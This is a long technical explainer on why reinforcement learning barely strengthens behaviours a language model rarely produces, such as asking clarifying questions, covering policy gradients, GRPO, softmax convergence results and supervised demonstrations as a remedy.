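# Why reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behaviour a model never produces, and how demonstrations supply it

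## How a model learns from its own samples

Reinforcement learning trains a system on its own attempts. The system produces an attempt, a program or a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text, and usually after some training on example conversations. It has improved models most at mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, but developers also use it to shape habits, such as whether a model admits that it does not know something.

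Reinforcement learning scores attempts that the model generates itself, so it can only act on behaviour the model already produces. When a rewarded behaviour appears even occasionally, training makes it more frequent. Even a large reward has no effect on a behaviour that never appears, so the trainer has to introduce that behaviour some other way, most often by training the model on examples of it.

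### An assistant that guesses

A user types only "recommend a laptop". The message leaves out the budget and what the laptop is for, so the useful reply is a short question. The assistant usually lists laptops that fit a made-up budget instead.

The laptop request comes from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant. Over half lacked information that mattered for the answer, and on those queries the models tested, from 8 billion parameters up to frontier size, asked a follow-up question less than 11% of the time. Larger models were not clearly better. Guessing also led to infeasible plans in *Ask2Decide*, a set of 43 planning tasks introduced in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026). The first plans of four frontier models were infeasible on 58–98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5–28% when the models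 had all the facts from the start.

The newest models still seldom ask users questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on web browser tasks and gave them a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Over 3,330 runs, the agents asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24% of those were about a requirement the user had left out.

Models seem to have some ability to recognise when a question is ambiguous, even though they rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, the models often caught 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, even the models that asked for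 clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Since they already have some of the ability, reinforcement learning ought to be able to make them ask more often.

### Policy, rollout, reward

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Sampling software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the output is complete. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ on prompt $x$. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the model during training.

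The reward is a number that a grader assigns to a rollout. The grader may be a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, or a second model that predicts human preferences. For the laptop request, suppose the grader gives 1 to a reply that includes a question about the budget or intended use, and 0 otherwise.

A model can word that question in thousands of ways. The behaviour probability, $p$, is the total probability that the current model gives to all outputs that show the behaviour on a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.03 for the laptop request, about three replies in a hundred will ask. Su and Cardie found that models asked even less when the prompt included retrieved passages on the topic, so $p$ can differ for the same request when the text around it changes. A survey figure such as 11% is an average, and it could cover some prompts where the model asks half the time and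 many where it almost never does. The value of $p$ also depends on how the behaviour is defined. In PersonaCUABench, three quarters of the agents' questions missed what the user had omitted, so counting every question would have overstated how often the agents asked for the missing information.

### The policy gradient

Training then runs as a loop. The model produces rollouts, the grader scores them, an algorithm turns the scores into a small change of the weights, and the changed model produces the next batch. The change follows the policy gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest:

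$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward over the training prompts $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes output $y$ more probable. The advantage, $A(x,y)$, sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. Stanford's 2026 lecture slides *Policy Gradients* summarize the idea as "do more of the good stuff, less of the bad stuff".

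The subscript on the $\mathbb{E}$ means that the average runs over outputs $y$ sampled from the model itself, each weighted by how often the model produces it. This is why the expected push towards a behaviour depends on $p$.

In an example from the same slides, a simulated robot earns reward for moving forward. In five attempts, it falls forwards, falls backwards, stands still, takes one small step before toppling backwards, and takes a large step back followed by small steps forward. The trainer wants it to walk, but the robot learns to fall forwards because that attempt earned the most reward of the five.

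REINFORCE, the oldest form of the method, uses the raw reward instead of the advantage. This gives the correct update on average, but it is noisy. If every reward is positive, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled rollout, even when the rollout is bad. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, usually the average reward for the same prompt. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the model normally does. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, so a push of equal strength on every output, weighted by how often each occurs, cancels out.

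### Scoring within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes its baseline from several rollouts sampled for the same prompt, whereas earlier methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" for improving the reasoning of language models. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues explain that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

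Take eight rollouts on the laptop request, of which one asks and seven guess. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The reply that asked gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each guess gets about −0.38. The update makes that question more likely and the seven guesses somewhat less likely. GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a reply, as *FIPO* (2026) points out, so a polite opening sentence gets exactly as much credit as the question that earned the reward. (Full GRPO also clips the size of each change, and it may penalise drift away from a reference model, though many implementations leave the penalty out.)

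Now suppose that all eight replies guess. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a known weakness of GRPO on tasks that are far too hard or far too easy. If all eight replies get perfect scores, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is again 0.

A different grader, one that rewards a satisfied user, would make the problem worse and harder to notice. Suppose two of the eight guesses happen to hit the right budget. Those two get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six get about −0.58. The model learns to guess better and the average reward rises, so a trainer who looks only at that average would think training is going well. But nothing in the batch directly pushes the model towards asking, because none of the replies asked.

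In some domains, a model can get quite far by learning from its own samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. As Wang and colleagues recount, its developers applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with no example solutions, and habits such as checking its own work grew during training. This is consistent with the formula, because a model trained on most of the internet has seen many examples of people correcting themselves and will sometimes do the same before it receives any reward. Whether it will also sometimes ask about a laptop budget before being rewarded for it depends on the model.

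### Fixed data and fresh data

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer collects prompts with replies already judged to be good, and training raises the log-probability of each reply, token by token. Wang and colleagues show that the SFT gradient has the same form as the policy gradient, except that the replies come from a fixed dataset instead of from the model, and every reply has a weight of 1 in place of an advantage, so no one has to score the replies.

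Demonstrations can teach a behaviour the model lacks because the replies come from a dataset rather than from the model's own samples. If the dataset contains the reply "What is your budget, and what will you use it for?", training makes that reply more likely on every pass, whether the model would have produced it once in ten tries or once in ten million.

Imitation has limits, which is why trainers also use rewards. Stanford notes that a pure imitator cannot outperform whoever wrote the examples. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) adds a limit that bears on the running example. It describes a shopping assistant that must work out which object a user means and can either ask or answer. Fine-tuning taught the assistant to copy an oracle, a program that always chose correctly between the two. But copying gives no way to weigh one mistake against another, so the assistant made the same decisions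 however much a question inconvenienced the user. Reinforcement learning can take that inconvenience into account because it works from how each conversation turned out. Even so, every reinforcement learning run in that work started from the fine-tuned model.

On-policy data are outputs sampled from the model being trained, as in ordinary GRPO. In practice, the weights may have changed by a step or so since the sampling, and Wang and colleagues still count such data as on-policy. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a human writer, another model, or a much older version of the same model, so SFT on a bought or hand-written dataset is off-policy.

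A demonstration is an output that shows the wanted behaviour and that the model did not produce under its ordinary prompt, the one users will send. A person or a stronger model can write one. The model itself can also supply one if the trainer adds "ask if anything is missing" to the prompt, keeps the resulting question, and deletes the added instruction before training the model on that question.

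### Three ways to see nothing

Suppose a trainer runs GRPO on the laptop request for an afternoon and finds no reply in the log that asks a question. Three quite different states of the model could explain this result.

In the hardest case, $p$ is exactly zero. The model alone almost never causes this, because the function that turns its internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. The cause is usually the set-up around the model. Some sampling software discards all but the most likely tokens at each step, and if it discards every way of starting a question, no question can appear. A format rule that accepts only a product list has the same effect. More rollouts will not help as long as the set-up and the weights stay the same.

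Much more often, $p$ is tiny but positive. Suppose it is one in a million. A run over 10,000 similar prompts with eight rollouts each samples 80,000 replies, and the chance that at least one of them asks a question is about 8%. The formula does include a push towards asking, but this run will probably never sample a reply that produces it. With this many samples, a $p$ that small is in practice as bad as zero. More remedies are available than when $p$ is zero, though, because anything that makes questions more common, such as a different prompt, can make them frequent enough to sample.

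A group may also contain no questions because the draw was unlucky, even though $p$ is moderate. With $p$ at 0.1, a group of eight contains no question 43% of the time, so a trainer who sees eight guesses in one group has learned very little. The next group may well contain a question, and training can proceed from there without any demonstrations. But if an afternoon of groups contains only guesses, $p$ is very unlikely to be as high as 0.1.

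A row of zeros in the training log can have several causes, including a broken grader, which is worth ruling out first. The causes are easy to confuse, and a team that does so can waste money on demonstrations of something its model already does one time in ten, or on doubling its sampling budget to wait for a reply that its own software filters out.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, when they trained models to request facts from teammates. They write that a model may rarely generate useful questions early in training, so they added a few ready-made questions to the batches. A trainer whose model never seems to ask questions can also draw more rollouts, change the prompt or the reward until some questions appear, or fine-tune on written questions before reinforcement learning begins.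 Which of these is worth the money depends on how small $p$ is and how a small $p$ affects the update.

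## Why the expected update shrinks with the behaviour's probability

With the laptop grader that gives 1 for asking and 0 otherwise, the average reward on the prompt is the behaviour probability $p$. If $B$ stands for the set of all replies that ask,

$$J = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_{y \in B} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p.$$

So the gradient of the average reward is simply the gradient of $p$. Its size follows from the chain rule. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so $\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta p / p$, and therefore

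$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta p = p \, \nabla_\theta \log p.$$

The same rule, applied to each reply in $B$, gives a meaning to the two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{y \in B} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The fraction is the probability of reply $y$ among the replies that ask. So $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is the average update from one such reply, and the factor $p$ in front of it is the proportion of rollouts that ask. Subtracting a baseline does not change this expected update.

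In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and colleagues derive the same identity for a bandit, a problem in which the system picks one of a few actions and gets its reward immediately. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to language models whose answers a program grades as right or wrong.

Fine-tuning on a demonstration $y^*$ follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ instead, which has no factor $p$ because the trainer supplies the reply. If the demonstrations had the same distribution as the model's own questions, their average gradient would be exactly $\nabla_\theta \log p$, which is the reinforcement gradient divided by $p$. For a behaviour with $p = 0.0001$, this gradient is 10,000 times as large as the reinforcement gradient. Real demonstrations differ from the model's own questions, so the gradient's direction also changes.

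$\nabla_\theta \log p$ does not grow nearly enough as $p$ falls to make up for the small factor in front of it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and computes probabilities from these scores. Raising a token's logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by that amount times one minus the token's probability, a factor that never exceeds 1. As a token becomes less probable, the update from a demonstration therefore approaches its maximum, while the expected update from reinforcement goes to zero.

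### Two replies and one logit

The effect on training time is easiest to see in a model that can give only two replies, "ask" and "guess". Its only adjustable number is the logit $z$, and it asks with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At a logit of 0, the model asks half the time, at −4.6 it asks 1% of the time, and at −9.2 about once in ten thousand.

The slope of $p$ with respect to the logit $z$ is $p(1-p)$, which is the speed at which reinforcement moves $z$. Supervised training moves $z$ at the slope of $\log p$, which is $1-p$. Schaul and colleagues give the same two factors for their bandit. At $p = 0.01$, reinforcement moves $z$ at a speed of 0.0099, and a demonstration moves it at 0.99.

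To get the speed of $p$ itself, multiply both by the slope $p(1-p)$. Reinforcement gives $dp/dt = p^2(1-p)^2$ and supervised training gives $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$. One unit of time corresponds to one step at a learning rate of 1. The time that reinforcement needs to bring $p$ from a starting value $p_0$ up to one half is

$$T_{\text{RL}} = \int_{p_0}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \left[-\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{1/2} = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0},$$

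and the time that supervised training needs is

$$T_{\text{SFT}} = \int_{p_0}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{p(1-p)^2} = \left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{1/2} = 2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

For small $p_0$ the term $1/p_0$ dominates the reinforcement time, whereas the supervised time contains only a logarithm.

| Starting probability | Reinforcement | Supervised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
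| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 | 981 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 14.8 | about 67,500 |

Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer multiplies the reinforcement time by roughly a hundred and adds about 4.6 units to the supervised time.

The behaviour stays rare for most of the reinforcement training. Starting from one in ten thousand, $p$ takes half of the 10,017 units to reach two in ten thousand, and 90% of them to reach one in a thousand. A trainer who stopped after 1,000 units would see $p$ rise only from 1 to about 1.1 in ten thousand, and would probably conclude that the method had failed. Supervised training for the same 1,000 units would have raised $p$ to about 99.9%.

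A larger learning rate shortens both times equally, so their ratio doesn't change. In this toy model, the trainer could compensate by raising the rate for reinforcement only, by a factor of $1/p$. But a real batch mixes many prompts under one learning rate, and a rate that suits a behaviour with $p = 0.0001$ would badly damage the model's replies to prompts where it already succeeds half the time. Some algorithms, including GRPO and the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, rescale the update for each prompt, but they still need at least one success in the batch.

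### When a mediocre reply wins first

With two replies and exact gradients, $p$ always rises, though slowly. With three or more, the probability of the best reply can fall for a long time.

Give each action $a$ its own logit $\theta_a$, and let a softmax, the many-action version of the logistic function, turn the logits into probabilities. The expected update is then

$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \pi_a \,(r_a - \bar r),$$

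where $\pi_a$ is the probability of the action, $r_a$ its reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward. The bracket is the advantage. A rare action with a large advantage can therefore grow more slowly than a common one with a modest advantage.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The paper doesn't name the actions, but in the laptop example a grader could give 1.0 for asking about the budget, 0.9 for a list covering several price ranges, and 0.1 for a list that guesses one budget. The starting probabilities are 1%, 5% and 94%, so the average reward is 0.149.

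| Reply | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Speed of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.851 | +0.0085 |
| Several price ranges | 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.751 | +0.0376 |
| One guessed budget | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

The question has the largest advantage, yet the logit of the price-range list grows more than four times as fast because the model produces the list five times as often. At first, both take probability from the guess. As the updates continue, the question climbs to about 3% while the list passes 50%. The question then shrinks to about 2% by the time the list reaches 90%. At that point, the list's logit is growing at about 0.057 and the question's at about 0.003. Because probabilities must add up to one, the question keeps losing share even though its logit is still rising, and it later falls below its initial 1%.

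This continues as long as the model sometimes guesses the budget, because those guesses keep the average reward below 0.9 and so give the price-range list a positive advantage. When the model almost always gives the list, the question gains on it only if the question is at least $(r_2 - r_3)/(2(r_1 - r_2))$ times as probable as the guess. This threshold is 4 for these rewards, and would be about 44 if the list earned 0.99 instead of 0.9.

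From this start, the policy in Mei and colleagues' experiment took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the mediocre action. When they swapped the two actions' probabilities, so that the best action started at 5% and the mediocre one at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations.

This problem arises only if some other reply earns partial credit. If the grader gives a reward of exactly 1 for asking and 0 for everything else, the average reward is $p$, and a small step along its exact gradient cannot lower $p$. But a grader that rewards user satisfaction gives a high reward to a lucky or broad guess, so a trainer who uses one should expect the problem.

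Turner and Einhorn's forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes the problem informally. In their example, training rewards a model for continuing "We had a" with "wedding" or "party", and rewards "wedding" more. A party at one particular restaurant chain would earn an even higher reward, but the model may never produce that sentence, and meanwhile training keeps strengthening "wedding". Turner and Einhorn blame the way standard methods compute the advantage. A commenter replied that the problem is exploration in general, because it affects any method that updates only on what it has observed. The softmax example favours the commenter's view, since its advantages are exact and the best action still falls behind.

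### Convergence without a useful deadline

Mei and colleagues proved that the softmax policy gradient method always reaches the best policy eventually, but *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can take longer than any practical computation.

Mei and colleagues assume a separate logit for every action in every situation, and an exact gradient rather than one estimated from samples. Under these assumptions, the gap between the best possible reward and the current one after $t$ steps is at most a constant divided by $c^2 t$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has during training. They show that $c$ is always above zero, so the gap shrinks to zero from any starting point with finite logits. If all $K$ actions start out equally likely, $c$ is at least $1/K$ and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. But $c$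 can be tiny from a poor start, and because the bound depends on $c^2$, lowering $c$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the number of steps needed to guarantee a given gap by 10,000.

Li and colleagues built a problem in which $c$ becomes extremely small. It is a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. The best action in one situation yields more reward than a safe alternative only if the policy already acts well in earlier situations. So the best action keeps losing probability while the policy is still learning how to act in those situations. The further along the chain a situation is, the longer this goes on, and the lower the probability of its best action falls before it starts to rise.

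Roughly, each link takes the time of the link two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one link takes 1,000 iterations, then, leaving constants aside, the next in that sequence takes about 32,000, the one after it 5.6 million, and the fourth 13 billion. For a problem with $|S|$ situations, learning rate $\eta$ and discount factor $\gamma$ (which sets how far ahead rewards count), the total is at least

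$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$$

iterations, where $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to". That is how long the method can take merely to come within 0.07 of the best average value, on a scale where immediate rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The two theorems are compatible because the first leaves $c$ unspecified. Li and colleagues note that the constant in the earlier bound can grow prohibitively with the number of situations and the length of the horizon. The gap does eventually shrink like $1/t$, but only after a wait whose length the first theorem doesn't specify.

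In the chain problem, all available actions start with equal probability, so the best action is common at first, but training then makes it rare. A trainer who measures an adequate $p$ before the run therefore cannot assume it will stay adequate, at least where a behaviour brings reward only after the model has learned something else. This may apply to a model that asks a good question but cannot yet use the answer.

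A rare action can also take much longer to learn when it has more rivals. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit with $K$ actions, all with positive average rewards, and a weak starting policy that gives the best action a small probability $x$. Ordinary on-policy training stays near worse policies for at least the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. With two actions this is $1/x$, the same order as in the one-logit calculation. With three it is $1/x^2$, so for $x = 0.01$ the minimum wait rises from the order of 100 steps to the order of 10,000.

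One remedy is to refresh the rollouts less often. The trainer samples from the current model, then takes many gradient steps on that fixed, reward-weighted data before sampling again. If each round runs to completion, the new probability of every action is its old probability times its reward, divided by the average reward. The best action always earns at least the average, so its probability never falls. In the three-reply example, each full round would multiply the odds of the question against the price-range list by $1.0/0.9$, and the question would become more likely than the list after 16 rounds. With a refresh about every $1/x$ steps, training gets close to the best policy in on the order of $(1/x)\log(1/x)$ steps, which is about 460 for $x = 0.01$, ignoring constant factors.

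That removes the extra powers of $1/x$ that came from the competition, but one power remains because the fixed data come from the model, so the best action makes up only a fraction $x$ of them. The bound also assumes unlimited samples. With a finite batch and a small enough $x$, the fixed data would contain no example of the best action, and repeating the steps on them would not help.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that on some problems, softmax gradient ascent stays at least 0.9 below the best achievable value for a number of iterations proportional to the number of actions. A language model chooses among a vast number of possible replies, but many of them amount to the same behaviour, so the number of replies overstates the difficulty.

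### The delight gate

If common bad replies prop up a mediocre one, a trainer could try giving them less weight. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, proposed a rule that does this. He defines the surprisal of an action as $\ell_a = -\log \pi_a$, which is large for improbable actions, and "delight" as the advantage times the surprisal. An unlikely action that does well has large positive delight, and an unlikely action that does badly has large negative delight. Each term of the policy gradient then gets a weight

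$$w_a = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(r_a - \bar r)\,\ell_a}{\eta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta$ here is a temperature that sets how sharp the gate is. Actions that the policy already favours have little surprisal, so their weight stays near one half. Rare successes get a weight near 1 and rare failures a weight near 0. At zero temperature, the gate removes every action with a negative advantage. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) calls the rule "deliberately biased", because it no longer estimates the gradient of the average reward.

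Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analysed the gate's effect when the policy puts almost all its probability on one mediocre action. Without the gate, actions worse than the mediocre one lower the average, which gives the mediocre one a positive advantage, as the guessed budget did. When the gate suppresses their contribution, the best action's logit grows faster than the mediocre one's, provided that the best action has at least a $1/K$ share of the remaining probability. Other actions that are better than the mediocre one either help the best action or don't affect it.

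For the zero-temperature version, they bound the time until the best action catches up, or the policy leaves the neighbourhood where the analysis applies, by

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(1)}.$$

Here $\pi_0(j)$ and $\pi_0(1)$ are the starting probabilities of the mediocre action and the best one, $\Delta$ is the difference in their rewards, and $\varepsilon_0 = 1 - \pi_0(j)$ is the total starting probability of all actions other than the mediocre one. The method also provably converges to the best policy, with a gap that eventually shrinks like $1/t$, at zero temperature and at any fixed positive temperature.

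Mei and Osband describe the escape time as logarithmic in the starting ratio, but the bound also contains $1/\varepsilon_0$. If the best action holds most of the leftover probability, $\varepsilon_0$ is about equal to $p$, and the bound is of order $(1/p)\log(1/p)$. Wang and colleagues obtained the same order by refreshing rollouts less often.

The gate also could not have removed the factor $p$, because its weights never exceed 1. When the only replies are "ask" and "guess", ordinary policy gradient widens the gap between their logits at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. The zero-temperature gate widens it at $2p(1-p)^2$, which is slightly slower when $p$ is small. Without a third reply to strengthen the guess, the gate has nothing useful to remove. It reduces competition from mediocre replies but does little for a behaviour that is merely rare.

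The simulations fit this reading. Mei and Osband used three actions with rewards of 1, $1-\Delta$ and 0, started the policy with almost all its probability on the middle action, and reduced $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew faster than $1/\Delta$ with ordinary policy gradient, but roughly in proportion to $1/\Delta$ with the gate.

### How much of this carries over to a language model

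Reinforcement learning can in principle strengthen a rare behaviour, since a softmax never gives it a probability of exactly zero and exact gradients eventually find the best action. But a small $p$ shrinks the expected update, so reinforcement takes longer, and because $p$ is also the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, it takes more samples. Saying that it "cannot" do so is fair shorthand when the time needed is a million units and the run lasts a thousand. It is literally true only where the set-up filters the behaviour out, or where no sampled rollout contains it and nothing else in the training changes its probability.

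That last condition often fails for language models. In the softmax results, each action has its own logit in each situation, so an update on one prompt doesn't affect the others. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one can change its behaviour on others. Suppose a model often asks for the travel date when a user wants a flight, and training rewards it for doing so. The same update may make it more likely to ask about budget when a user wants a laptop, even if no laptop rollout has ever contained a question.

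This transfer can be fast. When an update changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the log-probability of asking about the laptop changes by about $\nabla_\theta \log p \cdot \Delta\theta$, which has no factor $p$ if the update comes from other prompts. Suppose that training on flights adds 5 to the laptop logit. A starting probability of one in ten thousand then rises to about 1.5%, and from there direct reinforcement would need about 76 time units to reach one half instead of 10,017. Training on a related behaviour that the model already shows could therefore partly substitute for demonstrations.

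Shared weights can also slow learning. Schaul and colleagues measure the relation between two learning problems by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is negative when progress on one hurts the other. In their smallest example, two situations call for opposite actions and share a single bias term, and the cosine is −0.5 everywhere. If the policy starts out better in one situation, improving there can make it worse in the other. Its probability of success in the second situation is then small, and so is the gradient, so average performance stays flat for a long time before the policy learns that situation. In one set of their simulations, 20% of on-policy runs passed through a plateau where progress was slower than $10^{-5}$ per unit of time. When they trained the same policy by supervised learning, the interference was just as strong but the plateaus disappeared, because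 a situation with a low success rate still got a full-strength update.

For the laptop assistant, the competing situation would be a request that already includes the budget. Rewarding immediate answers to such requests may teach the model to answer immediately in general, making it less likely to ask for the budget when it is missing. Other training data can help or hurt depending on the mixture, and none of these theorems shows which will happen for a given model.

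The delight gate's guarantee also fails when situations share weights. Mei and Osband give an example with two situations and one shared probability $q$ of taking an action that earns +10 in one and −100 in the other. The best choice is $q = 0$, and ordinary policy gradient finds it. The zero-temperature gate discards the large penalty because its advantage is negative, so training settles at $q = 1/11$, where the average reward is about −4.1 instead of 0.

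They then tested the gate on a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, earning 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. They first trained the network to give one fixed digit for every image, for anywhere from 1 to 10,000 steps, and then let it learn from reward for 10,000 steps. Over 100 runs per setting, the final error rose with the amount of bad pretraining under ordinary policy gradient but stayed flat with the gate. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the network shares its weights across images and all nine wrong digits earn the same reward, whereas the proof assumes that every action has a different reward. Why the gate works there is still unknown. The network, with two layers of 100 units choosing among ten labels, is also much simpler than a model that writes whole replies.

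The identity $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$ holds for any network. The escape times are less general, because they assume exact gradients, steps proportional to the gradient, and one logit per action. Language models are usually trained with an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If a batch contained only one rare behaviour, this division could largely cancel the factor $p$ in an exact gradient. In a mixed batch, more frequent behaviours determine the divisor for the weights they share with the rare one, so the rare behaviour still contributes only a small part of each step.

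## What happens with a limited number of samples

An exact gradient averages over every reply the model could give. A real run estimates it from a handful of replies per prompt, and these usually contain no example of a rare behaviour. If a trainer draws $G$ independent rollouts for a prompt, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

If each rollout has probability $p$ of showing a behaviour, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of $G = 16$ rollouts is 81% at $p = 0.1$, 15% at 0.01 and 1.6% at 0.001. When $p$ is well below $1/G$, this chance is roughly $Gp$, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer appears in about a tenth as many groups.

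A group of failures has zero advantage throughout and produces no update, as happened when all eight laptop replies guessed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write GRPO's update in a form that covers every case. If $k$ of the $G$ replies succeed, the update for the prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big).$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the successful replies, and $\bar s_-$ is the average over the failures. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when half the replies succeed, 0.24 when one in 16 does, and 0 when all fail or all succeed.

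### A budget of 2,048 rollouts

Suppose each training step uses 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 2,048 in total, and the behaviour has the same probability $p$ on every prompt. At $p = 0.001$, a step yields about two successes on average. These usually come from different prompts, so about 126 of the 128 prompts have none. About one step in eight has no successes. At $p = 0.00001$, a success appears about once every 49 steps, or about 20 times in a run of 1,000 steps.

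These figures assume that every prompt calls for the behaviour. If only one prompt in ten lacks information the way the laptop request does, the average wait for a success at $p = 0.00001$ grows to about 490 steps, and the whole run yields about two successes. Dividing the rollouts differently, say into 32 prompts with 64 rollouts each, doesn't change the expected number of successes.

Groups without contrast are common even in mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, which records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each of 215,608 problems in 64 attempts. They calculate that 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong with 8 rollouts per problem, 32% with 16, and 17% with 64. Llama never solved 4% of the problems, and Bay and Yearick count these as lacking contrast at any group size. That goes too far, because the model has a 53% chance of failing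 all 64 attempts at a problem with a true $p$ of 1%.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more until the batch is full. For a rare behaviour with $p = 0.001$, only about one group in 63 has mixed rewards, so filling a batch of 128 groups takes about 129,000 rollouts. If the trainer fills the gaps with other prompts instead, the batch fills with prompts on which the model already succeeds sometimes, and the rare behaviour drops out.

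### A lone success among other updates

When a success does appear, GRPO gives it extra weight. With one success in a group of $G$, the mean reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the advantage of the success is

$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

When only one of 16 rollouts succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. Each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the formula for a success's advantage under binary rewards, $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the proportion of the group that succeeded. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the lone success an advantage of 0.94.

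Even with this extra weight, one success contributes only a small part of the update. The trainer averages over all 128 prompts, so the group containing that success counts for 1/128 of the total. In Bay and Yearick's formula, a prompt has a factor of 0.5 when half its replies succeed, about twice the 0.24 for the group with one success. An ordinary batch may contain dozens of such prompts. Their updates may have nothing to do with asking questions, or they may raise or lower $p$ through the shared weights.

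The gain from a success can also be lost before the next one. Suppose one success raises $\log p$ by 0.2, and rewards for direct answers on other prompts lower it slightly at every step. At one success per 49 steps, a loss of just over 0.004 per step cancels the gain before the next success arrives. The behaviour then becomes rarer, the waits get longer, and the trainer sees occasional successes in the log but no lasting increase in the behaviour.

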